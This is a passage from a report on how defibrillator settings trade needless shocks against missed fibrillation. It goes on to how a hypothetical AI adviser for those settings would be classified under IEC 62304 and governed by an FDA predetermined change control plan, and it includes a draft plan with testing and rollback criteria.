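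The result qualifies the radar example, where the main risk comes from making the detector less sensitive. A defibrillator's false alarms trigger treatment, which can itself do harm. The American College of Cardiology suggests that needless pacing may have contributed to the deaths, but says this needs further study.

Other trials had similar results. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, report that less aggressive settings in the PREPARE study reduced the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%. In ADVANCE III, longer detection times reduced treatments by 37%. An AI adviser for defibrillators would have to improve on these fixed settings, which doctors can choose without AI.

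### Fibrillation that working devices missed

Settings that make the device slower to treat leave less room for error when it counts heartbeats. After a large signal, the device raises the voltage threshold for marking a beat, then gradually lowers it. During fibrillation, signals vary in size, so the device may miss a small one that follows a large one. If the heart produces 300 signals a minute and the device misses a quarter of them, it counts 225, which is enough to trigger treatment at a limit of 200 but not at 230. The effect of changing the rate limit therefore depends on the voltage threshold, and vice versa.

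*When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review led from Barts Heart Centre in London, shows how hard such failures are to find. In 2020, the centre checked 849 patients whose devices used its modified settings and found no undetected arrhythmias over an average of 20 months. It kept the settings for its more than 4,000 defibrillator patients. Staff later identified six who had died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed. They found these cases because the devices happened to have transmitted data after the patients died.

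The first check found no cases among 849 patients, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 280, which is equivalent to 14 cases among 4,000 patients.

Larger post-mortem studies found similar failures. In one, device faults contributed to the deaths of 13 of 56 defibrillator patients, including some whose devices failed to treat an arrhythmia. In another, 6 of 24 devices examined after sudden deaths had responded unsatisfactorily. These rates can't be applied to all patients, because investigators are more likely to examine a device after a suspicious death.

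Device records can also be incomplete or wrong. A defibrillator has limited memory, so later events may overwrite its record of the fatal episode. Disconnecting its leads after death can add electrical noise to the record, and its clock may be wrong, which would give the fatal episode the wrong time. The Barts team recommends reading every device after death, preferably within 24 to 48 hours.

Experts differ on how much these failures should influence settings. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) argue in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* that randomised trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. They point out that doctors record a failure to treat in detail, whereas patients spared a needless treatment never find out. The Barts team replies, in effect, that many of the fatal failures go unrecorded.

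The trials are the stronger evidence on which settings save more lives overall, because they include deaths that nobody investigates. But with about 500 patients in each group, MADIT-RIT could easily miss a rare failure, and it tested only particular combinations of settings. The 2015 consensus statement took settings tested on some manufacturers' devices and adapted them for others without formal trials. Stiles and colleagues revised it after reports of harm. A case in *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* (Lee, Salazar and Tseng, 2021) shows why the manufacturer matters. During a test at its least sensitive setting, 1.5 millivolts (mV), a replacement device missed the patient's fibrillation completely and tried to pace the heart. Sensing was different in another manufacturer's device.

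One manufacturer, Abbott, has added a backup that examines a second electrical signal, recorded over a wider area of the heart, in case the main one is too weak (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*). This backup is a monitor in the sense used earlier, although both signals come from the same implant and some faults could affect both.

Automatic adjustment can also cause an arrhythmia directly. Sprenkeler, Hersbach and colleagues (2025), in *Ventricular fibrillation induced by atrial threshold search*, describe a 72-year-old man whose implant set off ventricular fibrillation while automatically testing how much energy it needed to pace the upper chambers. Limits on the final setting would not have prevented this, because the test itself caused the harm. Engineers need to assess the safety of a device's automatic tests as well as its final settings.

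### Software segregation under IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, divides software into three classes by the harm its failure could cause. Software is Class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, Class B if it could contribute only to non-serious injury, and Class A if it poses no unacceptable risk. Manufacturers must classify software on the assumption that it will fail, so they cannot put an AI adviser in a lower class by showing that its recommendations are right 99% of the time.

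Each part of a software system inherits the system's class unless the manufacturer documents why it can have a different one. That justification usually depends on segregation, the kind of isolation described earlier. For Class C software, the manufacturer must identify any segregation needed to control risk and explain how it remains effective. The standard gives the example of running the parts on separate processors that share no resources.

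The obvious arrangement for an AI that advises on defibrillator settings is to run it on a clinic computer with no connection to the implant. A doctor enters an approved value through the programmer, the external unit that changes the implant's settings, and a conventional guard in the programmer checks the value. The guard and the implant's detection software are Class C because an error in either could leave fibrillation untreated.

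Whether the adviser can have a lower class depends on what happens when its recommendation is wrong. IEC 62304 lets manufacturers take account of safeguards outside the software system, such as clinical procedures, hardware or independent software. A doctor's approval could count, but only if the doctor would notice a bad value. The guard alone does not justify a lower class if it permits a value that could make the device miss fibrillation in some patients.

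### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. A manufacturer that regularly retrains a device's AI model could therefore need to submit a new application for each version. To avoid this, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

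The guidance in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It is not legally binding, but Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it covers all three main routes to market. It has the same three-part structure as the FDA's December 2024 version, which it replaced:

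1. A description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
2. A modification protocol specifies the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and update procedure.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The main change in 2026 concerns the quality system manufacturers use to carry out these plans. On 2 February, a new rule replaced most of the FDA's own requirements with those of the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the two sets substantially similar, so manufacturers may need to reorganise their records but should not need a different safety argument.

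A plan covers changes to the product, such as retraining the model, but not a doctor's decision to change one patient's setting within the authorised range, which is normal use. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those changes. If different patients or hospitals will get different versions, the manufacturer must justify the difference in the plan.

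One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an AI adviser that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The manufacturer may retrain the software for a group of patients if it follows the authorised protocol. But if the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, it needs a new application, even though the plan included the retraining.

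The other example is a patient monitor whose manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. Each new version must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's sensitivity. Comparing each version with the original rather than the previous one prevents the slow drift described earlier.

### An example plan for a defibrillator adviser

Suppose a manufacturer's AI model recommends the voltage threshold at which a defibrillator counts a heartbeat. A lower threshold makes the device less likely to miss fibrillation but more likely to count electrical noise as heartbeats and give a needless shock. A doctor approves each recommendation. The following draft plan would let the manufacturer retrain the model once a year.

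| Part of the plan | Draft content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on new recordings from the same type of implant and lead; its purpose and inputs stay the same |
| Permitted range | 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 mV. Values above 0.3 require that the device detected the patient's fibrillation in a test at twice the recommended value, and that shocks start at 200 beats per minute or lower |
| Test data | Recordings from at least 299 patients whom the manufacturer has not used for training or earlier tests, each with a test at implantation and a later spontaneous episode of fibrillation |
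| Acceptance criteria | The recommended setting detects every later episode in time; false detections are no more common than with the original model and less common than with 0.3 mV for everyone |
| Release | A few clinics first, then the rest after a review |
| Rollback | Withdraw the new version after any confirmed failure to detect fibrillation at a setting it recommended, and review every patient whose setting it influenced |

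The range draws on a trial of a thin new defibrillator lead, described in *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead*. During tests at implantation, devices detected fibrillation at 1.2 mV in 120 of 123 patients. Under the draft plan, the adviser could recommend any of the three values for these patients. Another patient's device detected it at 0.9 mV, so the adviser could recommend 0.45 or 0.3 mV. Doctors set the remaining two patients' devices to 0.3 mV without testing values in between, so the guard would permit only 0.3 mV.

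The devices later treated 670 spontaneous episodes successfully, 99.9% of them at settings of 0.6 mV or lower, so there is very little evidence from daily life for higher values. The results also apply to only one lead, so the plan should not extend to another lead without new data.

The test uses the recording from implantation to choose a setting and the later episode to judge it, because fibrillation may produce weaker signals years later. Some recordings should come from devices read after death, because the test would otherwise leave out the most important cases, those of patients whose devices failed to save them.

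A model that missed fibrillation in 1% of patients would have less than a 5% chance of passing a test with 299 patients, but a model that missed it in 0.1% would still fail about a quarter of the time. The plan should state in advance what happens after a failure, because repeated attempts would raise the chance that a bad model passes.

Finding enough patients would be difficult. Only 94 people in the lead trial had spontaneous episodes that their devices treated, and some of those episodes were tachycardia. Even 299 patients would not rule out a miss rate of one in 500, which may be too high for a life-saving device. The FDA particularly encourages manufacturers of implantable and life-sustaining devices to discuss their plans early, and a good first question would be what miss rate is acceptable.

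Restoring the old model does not change settings that doctors have already programmed, so rollback also requires checking those settings. The manufacturer needs a list of every patient whose setting followed advice from the withdrawn version. Doctors could return most of these patients' devices to 0.3 mV. Patients whose devices had counted noise as heartbeats would need individual review, because the change might bring back needless shocks. If reprogramming requires a clinic visit, the process could take weeks. Releasing each new version to a few clinics first would keep the list short.
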